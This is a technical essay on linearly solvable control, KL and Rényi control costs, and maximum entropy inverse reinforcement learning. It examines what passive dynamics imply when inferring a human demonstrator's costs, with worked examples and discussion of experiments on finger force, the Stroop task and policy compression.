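In one dimension with constant coefficients, λ = Rc²/b² always satisfies this condition, so the coupling is only a choice of units. With several channels, the same λ must work for all of them. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) still calls the condition key and requires it to hold for every state and time. *Path integral formulation of stochastic optimal control with generalized costs* (2014) points out that control through a noisier channel must therefore be penalized less than control through a quieter one.

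Kappen took the condition to its limit in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, where the demonstrator cannot exert any control in a direction without noise. This is the earlier requirement that noise and controls share the same channels, which *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) still imposes. In this framework, a machine is therefore easier to steer the noisier it is, and impossible to steer if it is perfectly reliable.

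Todorov acknowledged that the coupling is a limitation and replied that raising the state costs can partly compensate for it. In one dimension the compensation is exact. If b = 1 and c = σ, then λ = Rσ². Halving σ divides λ by four, and multiplying q by four restores the original balance between state costs and effort.

This reply works better for an engineer, who chooses q, than for an observer, who is trying to infer it. Suppose a treatment halves a person's tremor without changing their preferences or the effort of a given push. An observer who measures σ correctly both times will infer state costs four times as large after the treatment. Measuring σ incorrectly would add a further error. If the noise varies from place to place or between limbs, λ varies too, and no single rescaling of q can compensate.

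### A preference for error tolerance

The KL cost also favours states with several good continuations. Todorov illustrated this with a shortest-path problem on a graph, where every state except the goal costs 1 and the passive dynamics are a random walk along the edges. In one state, every available move lies on a shortest path, so the optimal demonstrator follows the random walk, incurs no control cost and has a cost-to-go equal to the length of the shortest path. In another state, the demonstrator has to deviate from the random walk, at a control cost of 0.6, and is worse off.

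A smaller graph lets us compute everything. States A and B are both two steps from the goal. From A the random walk leads to C or D, each of which leads straight to the goal. From B it leads to C or to a dead end E, whose only exit is back to B. Then v(C) = v(D) = 1 and v(A) = 2, with no control cost at A. For B, the linear equation is

z(B) = e⁻¹ [ ½e⁻¹ + ½e⁻¹z(B) ]

which gives z(B) = 0.073 and v(B) = 2.62. The demonstrator moves from B to C with probability 0.93, at a control cost of 0.45 nats per visit. The rest of the difference between A and B comes from occasional detours through E.

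More generally, suppose that the good continuations all have cost-to-go w and a total passive probability of s, and that the others have infinite cost-to-go. Then v(x) = q(x) + w − log s, so halving s adds 0.69 nats to v(x). The number of good continuations affects v(x) only through s, so splitting one of probability ½ into two equivalent ones of probability ¼ each leaves v(x) unchanged.

Such a preference is reasonable for a walker who may stumble, since a wide path leaves more room for error. But some people can take the narrow path just as easily. If the passive dynamics make A and B equally likely, a person who only counts steps might choose each half the time, whereas the model predicts A 65 per cent of the time. An observer who knew that all the other states had a state cost of 1 would explain the even split by giving B a state cost of 0.43, as if the person liked being there.

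The preference becomes smaller relative to the total cost as the state costs grow. If every step costs 40 instead of 1, the costs-to-go of A and B are 80 and 80.69, which differ by less than 1%. Todorov used this to compute shortest paths in a graph of 190,914 internet routers. With a state cost of 40, dividing v by 40 and rounding down gave every path length correctly. The state cost cannot be arbitrarily large, because exp(−q) eventually becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

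### Human movement

Todorov considered the KL form of the cost sensible and not particularly restrictive because it reduces to a quadratic energy cost in continuous problems. Experiments on human movement partly support this, but they are evidence against the coupling of control cost with noise.

In *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009) asked 15 people to press on two force sensors, with one finger of each hand, so that the two forces added up to a target of 4 to 16 newtons. They also measured how steadily each finger could press alone. The standard deviation of the force grew roughly in proportion to the force, averaging 0.82 per cent of it for the right index finger and 1.61 per cent for the left little finger.

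At equal force, these averages imply that the little finger's noise has nearly four times the variance of the index finger's. If we treat the variances as fixed in that ratio, a demonstrator with a KL cost on both forces minimises u₁²/σ₁² + u₂²/σ₂² for a given total force, and so presses with each finger in proportion to its σ². The little finger would then produce 79 per cent of the force. Someone who wanted only to minimise variability would produce 79 per cent with the index finger instead. The participants generally pressed harder with the index finger, though they shared the force more evenly than they would have if they were only minimising variability. O'Sullivan and colleagues were not testing KL costs, but participants with such a cost would have pressed harder with the little finger.

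The best-fitting cost function gave effort about seven times the weight of variability, and the largest part of effort was the plain sum of squared forces. So a quadratic cost describes the behaviour fairly well, provided its weights do not fall as the noise rises. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that squared force does not measure energy, because the energy a muscle uses to hold a force depends more closely on the force summed over time. The main argument for squaring the force is that the resulting cost predicts how people move.

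Even the quadratic cost changes with the load. *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces* (Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet, 2016) used a similar task with 14 people and targets of up to 28 newtons. From about 20 newtons upwards, effort relative to each finger's maximum strength mattered as much as absolute effort and variability hardly mattered, a shift that a single σ cannot reproduce.

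In the linearly solvable problem, σ also cannot depend on u, but human movement becomes more variable as the command grows, an effect called signal-dependent noise. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, describe this growth as linear and build it into their inverse method. If a strong command doubles the variance, the KL divergence gains ½(2 − 1 − log 2) = 0.15 nats at every step, in addition to the term for the push, and the total over a second grows without bound as the steps shrink. With coarser steps the total is finite, but the observer treats the extra scatter as part of the person's control effort, when it was an unwanted side effect.

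Researchers also disagree about where the scatter comes from. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021), in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, simulated a shin muscle with 200 motor units, each a nerve cell and the fibres it drives. Noise in these units did not explain most of the variability in force, or why the variability grows with the command. They attribute much of the variability to control, including feedback loops. If they are right, an observer who estimates σ from the scatter in a person's movements counts some of the effects of control as passive dynamics.

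Methods that treat noise and effort as separate parameters avoid the coupling. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) simulated reaching movements of a two-jointed arm and inferred the control cost, velocity cost, motor noise and sensory noise from the trajectories alone. The median relative error was 0.11, compared with 0.93 for a maximum-entropy baseline that did not explicitly model sensory noise. However, the method needs an approximate likelihood, and its search can get stuck in a local optimum, which cannot happen with Dvijotham and Todorov's convex objective.

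### Effort and log-probability

Outside laboratory tasks, an action's passive probability can be completely unrelated to the physical effort it takes. If a person without a purpose would take the stairs or the lift equally often, choosing either for certain has a KL cost of 0.69 nats, although only the stairs are tiring. Pressing a button that people rarely press has a KL cost of several nats but takes almost no energy.

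Todorov's method for approximating ordinary decision problems offers a way round this, because it chooses p so that every action has the right cost. When each action leads to its own next state, the requirement is q − log p(a) = cost(a), and so

p(a) = exp(q − cost(a)), with q = −log Σ exp(−cost(a))

If the stairs cost 3 and the lift costs 1, the state cost q is 0.87, and the passive probabilities are 0.12 for the stairs and 0.88 for the lift. Todorov tested the method on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear and ten levels of spending. The resulting policy was 0.9 per cent worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64 per cent worse.

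The construction works when someone already knows the action costs. It also changes the meaning of p, which now encodes those costs and need not describe what would happen without control. Someone observing a person usually knows neither the costs nor the uncontrolled behaviour.

The support constraint forbids transitions with p = 0. A person with no reason to move might stay in a chair indefinitely, and passive dynamics that reflected this would make standing up impossible. Replacing zero with a small probability makes the KL cost finite but arbitrary, because it is 6.9 nats for one in a thousand and twice that for one in a million.

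### Rényi divergences and attitudes to risk

KL divergence is not the only control cost that leads to a linear equation. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, replaced it with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter α:

D_α(p||u) = 1/(α(α − 1)) × log Σ p(x')^α u(x'|x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 0, this becomes KL(u||p). They also replaced the expected cost-to-go with (1/α) log Σ u exp(αv), which for small α is roughly the mean of the cost-to-go plus α/2 times its variance. The demonstrator is risk-averse when α is positive and risk-seeking when it is negative.

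The optimal choice is the same function of v as before, u* = p exp(−v)/G with G = Σ p exp(−v). Writing S for Σ p exp((α−1)v), we can substitute u* into the two parts of the objective:

D_α(p||u*) = log S / (α(α − 1)) + (1/α) log G

(1/α) log Σ u* exp(αv) = (1/α) log S − (1/α) log G

The terms in G cancel, and the sum is log S/(α − 1). Therefore v(x) = q(x) + log S/(α − 1). This equation is linear in exp((α−1)v), or in v when α = 1.

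Dvijotham and Todorov tried this on a simulated mass moving over two hills, one steep and slightly taller, the other broad. The state cost was lowest at the top of the taller hill, but small disturbances could push the mass off it. At α = −0.1 the mass spent more time on the taller hill, at 0.1 it spent more on the broad one, and at 0 it spent almost equal time on each.

For two normal distributions with the same variance, D_α equals the KL divergence for every α, so the control cost of a push is unchanged and depends on the noise in the same way. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) finds the same coupling in risk-sensitive problems, where directions with high noise variance must have a low control cost. The D_α family also doesn't make impossible transitions possible. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence can be finite even when u includes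 states that p rules out, but u* still gives them zero probability.

Later papers have extended the connection. Ito and Kashima (2024) derived reinforcement learning algorithms from it in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) establishes a continuous-time version that covers both risk-averse and risk-seeking control. This version too needs a matching condition.

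u* depends on v in the same way for every α, so the observer infers the same differences in cost-to-go whichever α they assume, but the state costs depend on α through q(x) = v(x) − log S/(α − 1). The table applies this to the corridor, using the same observed behaviour throughout.

| Assumed α | Inferred cost of room 1 | Inferred cost of room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0 (KL) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
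| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

All four rows fit the observed transitions equally well. An observer who assumes a KL cost concludes that the rooms are equally unpleasant, while one who assumes α = 1 concludes that the demonstrator hardly minds room 2.

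## What passive dynamics say about a human demonstrator

A pendulum's passive dynamics describe how it moves with the motor off, but a person has no equivalent off state. Someone who makes no effort over lunch still has a body, habits and limited attention, and each suggests a different p. The formula for u* is the same in every case, but an observer who picks a p is making a claim about the person, and that claim affects what the control cost of departing from p means.

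Researchers have interpreted the passive dynamics p as the way the body and the world move without control, as a habit, as the product of a limit on information processing, or as a computational convenience with no psychological content. Most of the relevant experiments ask people to choose among a few responses, so in them p amounts to a default policy over actions.

### The body and the world left alone

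Piray and Daw give the example of a rocket in a gravitational field. Gravity sets the default motion, and the thrusters burn fuel to change it. For a person, the equivalent default is what would happen if the muscles received no commands. This default, p, depends only on the body and its surroundings. A heavy rucksack or a gust of wind can change it, but practice, instructions and promises of money cannot. If a person's tendency toward one action grows with practice while the physical situation stays the same, something other than physics must be causing the growth.

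The physical interpretation suits posture and balance, where a person who relaxes falls over, but it works less well elsewhere. In continuous time it must penalise effort less where the noise is larger, but in the finger-force experiments of O'Sullivan and colleagues, people pressed harder with the steadier finger. Most decisions also have no meaningful physical default. A person shown the word "red" printed in green ink says nothing without muscle commands, so the support constraint would forbid every spoken response, as with the person in the chair. An observer can consider only the occasions when the person speaks, but physics then provides no basis for setting the odds of "red" against "green".

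### Habit

Piray and Daw suggest that the default policy may itself change slowly to follow what the agent usually does. Each time their simulated agent goes from state a to state b, the default probability of that move rises by a fraction α of its distance from one, and the model then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the default probability was p, the move now has weight p + α(1 − p) and the alternatives together still have 1 − p. The odds of the move have therefore gone from p/(1 − p) to

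p/(1 − p) + α

With their step size of 0.01, a person who starts with two equally likely options and takes the same one 1,000 times raises that option's odds from 1 to 11, a probability of 0.92. This raises the KL cost of taking the other option for certain from 0.69 nats to log 12, or 2.48 nats.

The default was trained over 1,000 episodes in a simulated four-room building with a goal in one room. When the goal moved within the same room, the agent with the trained default did better than one with a uniform default. When the goal moved to another room, the trained agent still tended to enter the old room and did worse. The habit grew stronger with λ, the weight of the control cost relative to reward. These simulations used no human data, but they show that the model implies a habit is a bias that a large enough reward can overcome, unlike a reflex.

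For human data Piray and Daw turned to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Reading is the more practised response, so people are slower and make more errors when they name the ink. In the model, colour naming has a default probability of 0.2, a correct answer has a reward of 2, and λ is 1. The probability of a correct answer is then

0.2 e² / (0.2 e² + 0.8) = 0.65

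With an even default it would be 0.88. Doubling the reward to 4 brings the 0.65 up to 0.93, so reward offsets the habit.

The comparison data came from 20 people tested by Krebs, Boehler and Woldorff (2010) in *The influence of reward associations on conflict processing in the Stroop task*. People could earn money for correctly naming two of the four ink colours, and they named those colours better. Conflicting words also interfered less with naming those colours, as long as the word was unrelated to a rewarded colour. The simulation reproduces the reduction in errors, but Piray and Daw chose the values 0.2 and 2 rather than fitting them. An error rate of 35 per cent is also far above what adults usually show in a Stroop task. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not establish its size.

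Another finding is harder to explain, which is that words naming a rewarded colour interfered more than other words, especially when the ink colour carried no reward. If the default reflected only practice at reading, this should not happen, since people have read "red" about as often as "green". The default could also include associations with reward, but p would then contain some of the value that an observer wants to keep in q.

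The model also implies that a larger reward always narrows the gap in errors between conflicting and matching words. If the default probability of the correct answer is 0.2 for conflicting words and 0.8 for matching ones, the gap is 32 percentage points at a reward of 2 and 6 points at a reward of 4. *Reward Associations Reduce Behavioral Interference by Changing the Temporal Dynamics*, a follow-up by Krebs, Boehler and colleagues (2013), again found that reward helped colour naming. But *Proactive reward in conflict tasks* describes mixed results in its review of earlier studies. In the Simon task, where people must ignore the side on which a stimulus appears, one study that tied rewards to particular stimulus features found the opposite of the Stroop pattern. Many of these studies measure conflict in response times, which the default-policy formula doesn't predict, so the mixed results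 are only partial evidence against the model.

The Stroop data don't uniquely support a KL cost either. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* fitted a different model to the same experiment, with free parameters for the cost of implementing control, the noise in the decision, slips and the satisfaction of being right.

There is more direct evidence that people have something like a learned default. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025) reanalysed data on human learning that researchers usually attribute to reward. It found a fast working memory that tracks outcomes but decays, and a slow process that strengthens whatever response a person has made to a stimulus, whether or not it was rewarded. The slow process performs at chance on its own, but combined with working memory it produces behaviour that looks like ordinary learning from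 reward. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (2026) fits a similar value-free habit model to individual users' posting. It represents a user's habit as an expected delay before the next post and updates that delay after each post.

However, a person can have a habit that doesn't combine with value in the way a KL cost requires. In the 2025 model, a choice comes from a weighted mixture of the two policies. Suppose habit gives the old response a probability of 0.9 and has half the weight. The person then makes the old response at least 45 per cent of the time, however high the stakes, unless the weight changes too. A KL demonstrator multiplies the default by exp(−v), so the old response can become arbitrarily rare as the stakes rise. Observing choices at very high stakes should therefore distinguish the two models.

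A habit should also persist after its outcome loses its value. When no action has any reward, a KL demonstrator follows the default. Piray and Daw use this to explain a finding in rats, which learn that a signal predicts a certain food and, separately, that a lever delivers it. The signal later makes them press that lever more, even when they are full. In the simulation, the signal raises the default probability of its food from 0.33 to 0.5, and the preference remains when all the rewards are zero. The 16 rats in the data showed the same persistence. If a person's tendency to choose an action vanished as soon as the outcome lost its value, or appeared before they had any chance to practise, that would be evidence against habit.

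### Limits on information processing

To adapt their behaviour to a situation, a person has to process information about it. If this processing takes effort or is limited, their behaviour will depend less on the situation than it otherwise would. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) describes three common ways to quantify the processing cost. An entropy cost penalises departures from uniform behaviour, a KL cost penalises departures from any given prior, and mutual information measures how much a person's actions depend on the situation.

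Mutual information is itself an average of KL divergences. Let P(s) be the frequency of situation s, and let m(a) = Σ P(s) π(a|s) be the person's average behaviour across situations. The mutual information is

I = Σ P(s) KL( π(·|s) || m )

With any other default d in place of m, the average divergence would be I + KL(m||d), which is never smaller. A person's own average behaviour is therefore the cheapest default they could have. If Q(s, a) is the reward of action a in situation s, in nats, the best policy is

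π*(a|s) ∝ m(a) exp( Q(s, a) )

This is the LMDP formula for a single step, except that m is not given in advance and must be consistent with the choices it helps to produce.

For example, suppose a clerk sorts letters into trays A and B, and the right tray is worth log 9, or 2.20 nats, more than the wrong one. If half the letters belong in each tray, m is even and the clerk sorts 90 per cent of them correctly. If three-quarters belong in A, solving for m gives m(A) = 0.8125. The clerk then puts 97.5 per cent of the A letters in the right tray but only 67.5 per cent of the B letters. This is consistent with m, because the share of all letters put in A is 0.75 × 0.975 + 0.25 × 0.325 = 0.8125. The clerk cares about the B letters as much as before, and the error rate on them rises from 10 to 32.5 per cent only because they are rarer. If the right tray were worth less than log 3, or 1.10 nats,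 more than the wrong one, the clerk would put every letter in A without looking.

An observer who uses the clerk's average behaviour as the default recovers the stakes from either kind of letter. For the A letters, the calculation is log(0.975/0.025) − log(0.8125/0.1875) = 3.66 − 1.47 = 2.20. When the clerk puts everything in A, the observer learns only that the stakes are at most 1.10.

Experiments could distinguish this default from a habit. In Piray and Daw's model, the default depends on the current state, so a clerk who has sorted B letters correctly for years puts them in B by default and incurs almost no control cost. The mutual-information cost uses one default for all situations, so telling B letters from A letters incurs the same control cost after years of practice as before. This single default also changes whenever the mix of letters changes.

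Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested the prediction about the mix. Policy compression is their name for reducing how much actions depend on the situation. They recruited 200 people online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one condition, a single image made up 60 per cent of the trials. When shown the other two images, people pressed the key that was correct for the common image more often than the other wrong key, although both were equally unlikely to earn a reward. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations. When the three images were equally common, people showed no such preference.

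In another task, two of the images each had two keys that were always rewarded, and one of those keys was also the correct key for the third image. People preferred the shared key, with effects of 0.31 and 0.34, whereas a softmax rule without a default predicts equal use of two equally rewarded keys. When the last task cut the time allowed from two seconds to one, people's actions depended less on the image, they earned less reward, and they more often pressed the key that was correct for most images.

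Lai and Gershman designed the experiments to test these predictions, and they also fitted the models to each person's choices and response times. The fit was less decisive than the pattern of choices because several versions of the compression model scored almost equally well, and they chose among the models mainly by comparing simulations with the data. Most participants earned less than the maximum reward possible for the amount of information they used, so compression doesn't explain all of their mistakes.

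*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) provides a sharper contrast with ordinary softmax. Participants saw six images and chose among seven keys. Each image had one best key, and the seventh key was a safe option that always gave a small reward. As the preference for reward weakens, ordinary softmax approaches equal use of all seven keys, while a compressed policy approaches constant use of the safe one. With shorter deadlines (2, 1 and 0.5 seconds), people chose the safe key more often and used fewer different keys. Most came fairly close to the best reward possible for the complexity of their policy, but 13 participants earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time, which no version of optimal compression predicts. The study tested qualitative predictions with regressions and did not estimate a control cost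 for each person.

Economists reached a similar formula from a different starting point. In a 2015 paper on rational inattention, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay considered a person who doesn't know how good the options are and decides how much to find out before choosing. The clerk fits this description too, since they don't know which tray is right until they look. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the cost of information takes an entropy form, the choice probabilities follow a softmax rule. This result applies to a single decision. In a sequence, what the person learns at one step changes what they believe at the next, so the state has to include their beliefs. An LMDP whose states are only places in a corridor omits those beliefs.

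A limit on information processing doesn't by itself imply a KL cost. If a shopkeeper has always charged 10 for an item and p puts all its probability on that price, the KL cost of changing it is infinite, whether the new price is 11 or 100. The Wasserstein distance, which the 2025 paper on bounded rationality uses instead, depends on how far the probability has to move, so it is 1 for a change to 11 and 90 for a change to 100. If actions have a natural order and people find small adjustments easier than large ones, that is evidence against a KL cost.

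### A computational convenience

An observer can also use the KL cost without believing that anybody incurs it, because it makes the Bellman equation linear and gives an answer close to that of the original problem. For example, if the passive dynamics give equal probability to two options worth 3 and 0, their combined value is log(0.5e³ + 0.5) = 2.36 instead of the maximum, 3. The shortfall is never more than −log p, where p is the probability of the best option under the passive dynamics. That limit is 0.69 nats here, which would hardly matter if the options were worth 30 and 0.

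Piray and Daw tested the approximation on 100 decision trees, each seven levels deep with random costs between 0 and 10. With a uniform default policy, the average cost was nearly optimal. In one of their other simulations, they set λ to 10 to stop the exponentials from overflowing, so that value is not evidence of how much anyone dislikes control.

If p is only a convenience for the observer, the person may be an ordinary cost minimiser, and the conclusions should hold when the observer changes p or λ. A stable bias in the person's behaviour is evidence that p is more than a convenience. Lai and Gershman's participants preferred the shared key to another with the same reward, and an observer's choice of algorithm cannot have caused that preference. Using p for convenience is also riskier in the inverse problem than in the forward one, because an ordinary cost minimiser would never choose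 the worse of two options, yet people do, and the observer infers the difference in cost from how often they do.

Piray and Daw propose that the brain uses the approximation. The default p then has psychological content, because it describes the later choices that the person assumes while planning. Habit can set p, but the penalty for departing from it exists for a separate, computational reason. It makes planning tractable and does not represent energy or any other resource. Piray and Daw suggest that the brain cannot make the approximation exact by shrinking λ, because neurons can represent very large and very small numbers only with limited precision.

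### The same choices from random errors

A person with no control cost can produce the same choice probabilities. Suppose someone tries to pick the better option but misjudges the value of each by a random amount. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. Econometricians use the same mathematics but assume that the person makes no mistakes, and they interpret the random amounts as passing tastes that affect the person's reward but that the observer can't see. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the entropy term in machine-learning models equals the average contribution of these tastes, and asks why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy for its own sake.

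If Todorov's coin is again treated as a choice between options worth 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time in all three cases, but the choice has a different value to them in each. Someone making errors gets the plain average, 0.73. A KL demonstrator gets that average minus the control cost of 0.11, which is 0.62. Someone with passing tastes gets log(e + 1) = 1.31, because they pick the option with the lower average value only when they prefer it.

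| Source of the randomness | Value of having the choice | Value if the worse option is removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL control cost | 0.62 | 1.00 | +0.38 |
| Errors of judgement | 0.73 | 1.00 | +0.27 |
| Passing tastes | 1.31 | 1.00 | −0.31 |

Removing the worse option helps the first two people and harms the third. A helper cannot tell which of them it is dealing with from a record of the 73 and 27 per cent, but might be able to from an earlier decision, such as whether to face this choice or accept a sure reward of 0.9. The person with passing tastes should favour the choice. The KL demonstrator and someone who knows they make errors should both favour the sure reward, so those two remain hard to tell apart.

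A default that favours one option is only weak evidence for compression. Lai and Gershman's results count against softmax without a bias, because its errors don't favour any particular option. But adding a constant bias b(a) to the value of each action gives probabilities proportional to exp(b(a)) exp(Q(s, a)), which is the compression formula when b(a) = log m(a). The stronger evidence is that the bias shifts with the frequency of the images and grows under time pressure, which a constant bias would not do.

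### Whether the control cost counts as a preference

These distinctions matter to someone who wants to help the demonstrator, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what the demonstrator will do. If the control cost is effort that the person feels and would rather avoid, it is part of what they care about, and a good outcome for them has a low total of state and control costs. If the control cost is an artefact of how they compute, only the state cost q describes their interests, and their departures from the path with the lowest total state cost are mistakes.

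Suppose someone finds an evening of piano practice 1.5 nats better than television but by default practises only one evening in ten. Under the formula, they practise 33 per cent of the time. A friend could press them to practise every evening, but they would still have to overcome the default themselves, at a control cost of log 10, or 2.30 nats. The friend could instead move the piano into the living room, which we suppose makes practice and television equally likely by default. The table gives the value of an evening to this person, counting television as zero.

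| | Control cost counts | Only q counts |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Pressed to practise every evening | −0.80 | 1.50 |
| Piano moved, default now even | 1.01 | 1.23 |

Pressuring the person makes them much worse off if control is effort they feel, and much better off if it is an artefact. Moving the piano helps in both cases, so changing the default is the safer choice for a friend who doesn't know which case applies. Lai and Gershman connect their results to policies of this kind, such as automatically enrolling employees in a pension. In their theory, though, the default is the person's average behaviour, so a helper can change it only by changing the situations the person meets or which actions are rewarded in them.

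A strict limit on information processing fits neither column. Lai and Gershman derive the compressed policy as the best one available to a person who can process only so much information. The penalty on information then follows from the limit, like a shadow price in economics. The clerk may not mind effort at all. Only q counts, but because the limit is fixed, urging the clerk to take more care over B letters will lead to more mistakes with A letters. Participants used a similar amount of information on average across the control conditions of the three tasks, and people who used more in one task tended to use more in the others, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57. A fixed personal limit would produce this pattern, but so would a stable willingness to try. Lai and Gershman say that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their experiments.

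People's choices do not settle whether they feel the cost. In experiments that Piray and Daw cite, people avoid mentally demanding tasks, as they would if control were unpleasant. But an agent that uses the KL cost as a planning shortcut also avoids such tasks, because the cost lowers the value it computes for any state in which it will have to depart from its default. Brain signals do not settle the question either. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* reports that in mice the dopamine signals associated with reward are weaker when behaviour depends more on the situation. This suggests that the brain subtracts a penalty for complexity from reward, but it could use the result for learning without the animal feeling the penalty.

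Part of the control cost may be time. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, people whose actions depended more on the image also took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. A person has good reason to care about the extra time when in a hurry, but may not on a free afternoon. Control is also not always unpleasant. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that people sometimes seek out more complex behaviour in games without an explicit reward, because it gives them more influence over what happens.

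The default may also carry information about what is good for the person. Piray and Daw point out that the same formula describes Bayesian inference, with the default as a prior built from policies that have worked reliably before. On that account, someone who keeps to a familiar route despite the promise of a faster one is giving weight to experience, not avoiding effort or making a mistake in computation. A helper who removes the default and acts on q alone would discard evidence that the person had reason to use.

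## Uniform passive dynamics and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

An observer who knows nothing about a person's body or habits can assume that, without control, every possible next state is equally likely. Many observers make this assumption without stating it, because they use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described each path by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looked for a distribution over paths whose average features match the demonstrator's. Many distributions do. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which commits the observer to no preference beyond what the features require. In a world without chance, the result is

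P(path) = exp(−total cost of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−total cost) over all paths. Under optimal control in an LMDP, the corresponding formula is

P(path) = p(path) exp(−total state cost of the path) / z(start)

Dvijotham and Todorov compared the two, found them identical when the passive dynamics are uniform, and concluded that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning inverts an LMDP with those dynamics. Until then it had been unclear whether the method was inverting a decision problem at all, and if so, which one.

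### A correction for the number of exits

The conclusion is exact if "uniform" means that all paths have the same passive probability. But passive dynamics are distributions over next states, and uniform steps do not generally make paths equally likely. If state x has k(x) possible next states, a uniform random walk moves to each with probability 1/k(x). The passive probability of a path is the product of these fractions, or exp(−Σ log k(x)), summed over the states the path leaves. The two formulas therefore agree only if

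maximum entropy cost of x = q(x) + log k(x)

The correction comes from the entropy of the controlled dynamics, which equals log k(x) − KL(u||uniform). A maximum entropy demonstrator behaves as if each step earned a reward equal to this entropy, while an LMDP demonstrator incurs only the KL term as a control cost. The maximum entropy demonstrator therefore gets a bonus of log k(x) in every state, and needs a state cost higher by the same amount to behave like the LMDP demonstrator.

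An observer who fits a separate cost for each state will not see a difference in the data between the LMDP and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Uniform passive dynamics cancel from the log-odds of behaviour, so both methods give the same cost-to-go and differ only in the state costs. In the two-room corridor, where each room has two possible next states, an LMDP cost of 0.69 nats per room corresponds to a maximum entropy cost of 1.39 nats.

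The difference matters when the number of exits varies. Suppose a pedestrian with a state cost of 1 everywhere crosses an open square, where each position has 8 exits, and a corridor, where each has 2. If the pedestrian is an LMDP demonstrator with uniform passive dynamics, a maximum entropy observer infers a cost per step of 1 + log 8 = 3.08 in the square and 1 + log 2 = 1.69 in the corridor. The gap of 1.39 nats comes from the layout, not from a preference for corridors. If the square is then fenced so that each position has only 2 exits, the observer's old estimate is too high by 1.39 nats per step. For a route with three steps in the square, the observer will underestimate the odds that the pedestrian takes it rather than an unchanged route by a factor of 64.

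Conversely, if the pedestrian follows the maximum entropy model with equal costs everywhere, an LMDP observer will wrongly infer that they like open squares.

The two models can fit the same data differently when costs depend on a few features instead of being set separately for each state. Ziebart and colleagues described roads by 22 features, such as speed, number of lanes and type of turn, but not the number of successors. They also learned a fixed cost per road segment, equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving. A fixed cost can absorb log k(x) only if every segment has the same number of successors.

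The correction also explains why Z can be infinite even when every state has a positive cost, a problem that Ziebart and colleagues noted. In the two-room corridor, the number of paths to the exit grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each extra step, so Z is finite only if a step costs more than log 1.62 = 0.48 nats. A maximum entropy cost of 0.3 corresponds to an LMDP state cost of 0.3 − 0.69 = −0.39, which is a reward of 0.39 nats for each step inside. This reward exceeds the control cost of never leaving, 0.21 nats per step, so Z is infinite. In an LMDP with positive state costs, z is always finite because it is an average of numbers below 1.

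For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, point out that the demonstrator then appears to optimise the reward plus the log-probability of the transitions. This wrongly treats chance as something the demonstrator can influence, as the LMDP did with the gamble. A later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each action depend only on what has already happened. It is equivalent to a KL cost on actions with a uniform default policy, and the correction becomes the logarithm of the number of actions.

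### Uniform steps or uniform paths

Physicists have studied the same distinction in random walks. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (2008) compares the ordinary random walk, which moves to each neighbour with equal probability, with the maximal entropy walk, which makes all paths of a given length between two given points equally likely. The two walks are the same on a regular lattice, but on an irregular one the maximal entropy walk concentrates in the largest roughly spherical region without defects.

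For example, a person in room 1 can stay or go to room 2, and a person in room 2 must go back to room 1. An ordinary random walk spends 67 per cent of the time in room 1 and a maximal entropy walk spends 72 per cent, because staying in room 1 allows more possible continuations than going to room 2.

If all the paths considered have the same length and endpoints, the maximal entropy walk gives them equal passive probabilities, which cancel. Dvijotham and Todorov's conclusion then holds without correction. But this walk is an odd description of a person without a purpose. The probability of each step depends on how many routes lie ahead of it, even far away, so a person wandering aimlessly would need to know the whole layout.

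Ziebart and colleagues nevertheless had a good reason to prefer equal probabilities for paths. They considered three routes from A to B with the same total cost, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while a rival model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives the separate route a half and the others a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues objected that the rival penalises routes for branching and gives different probabilities for the return trip. An LMDP with a uniform random walk also gives a half, a quarter and a quarter, so the same objection applies.

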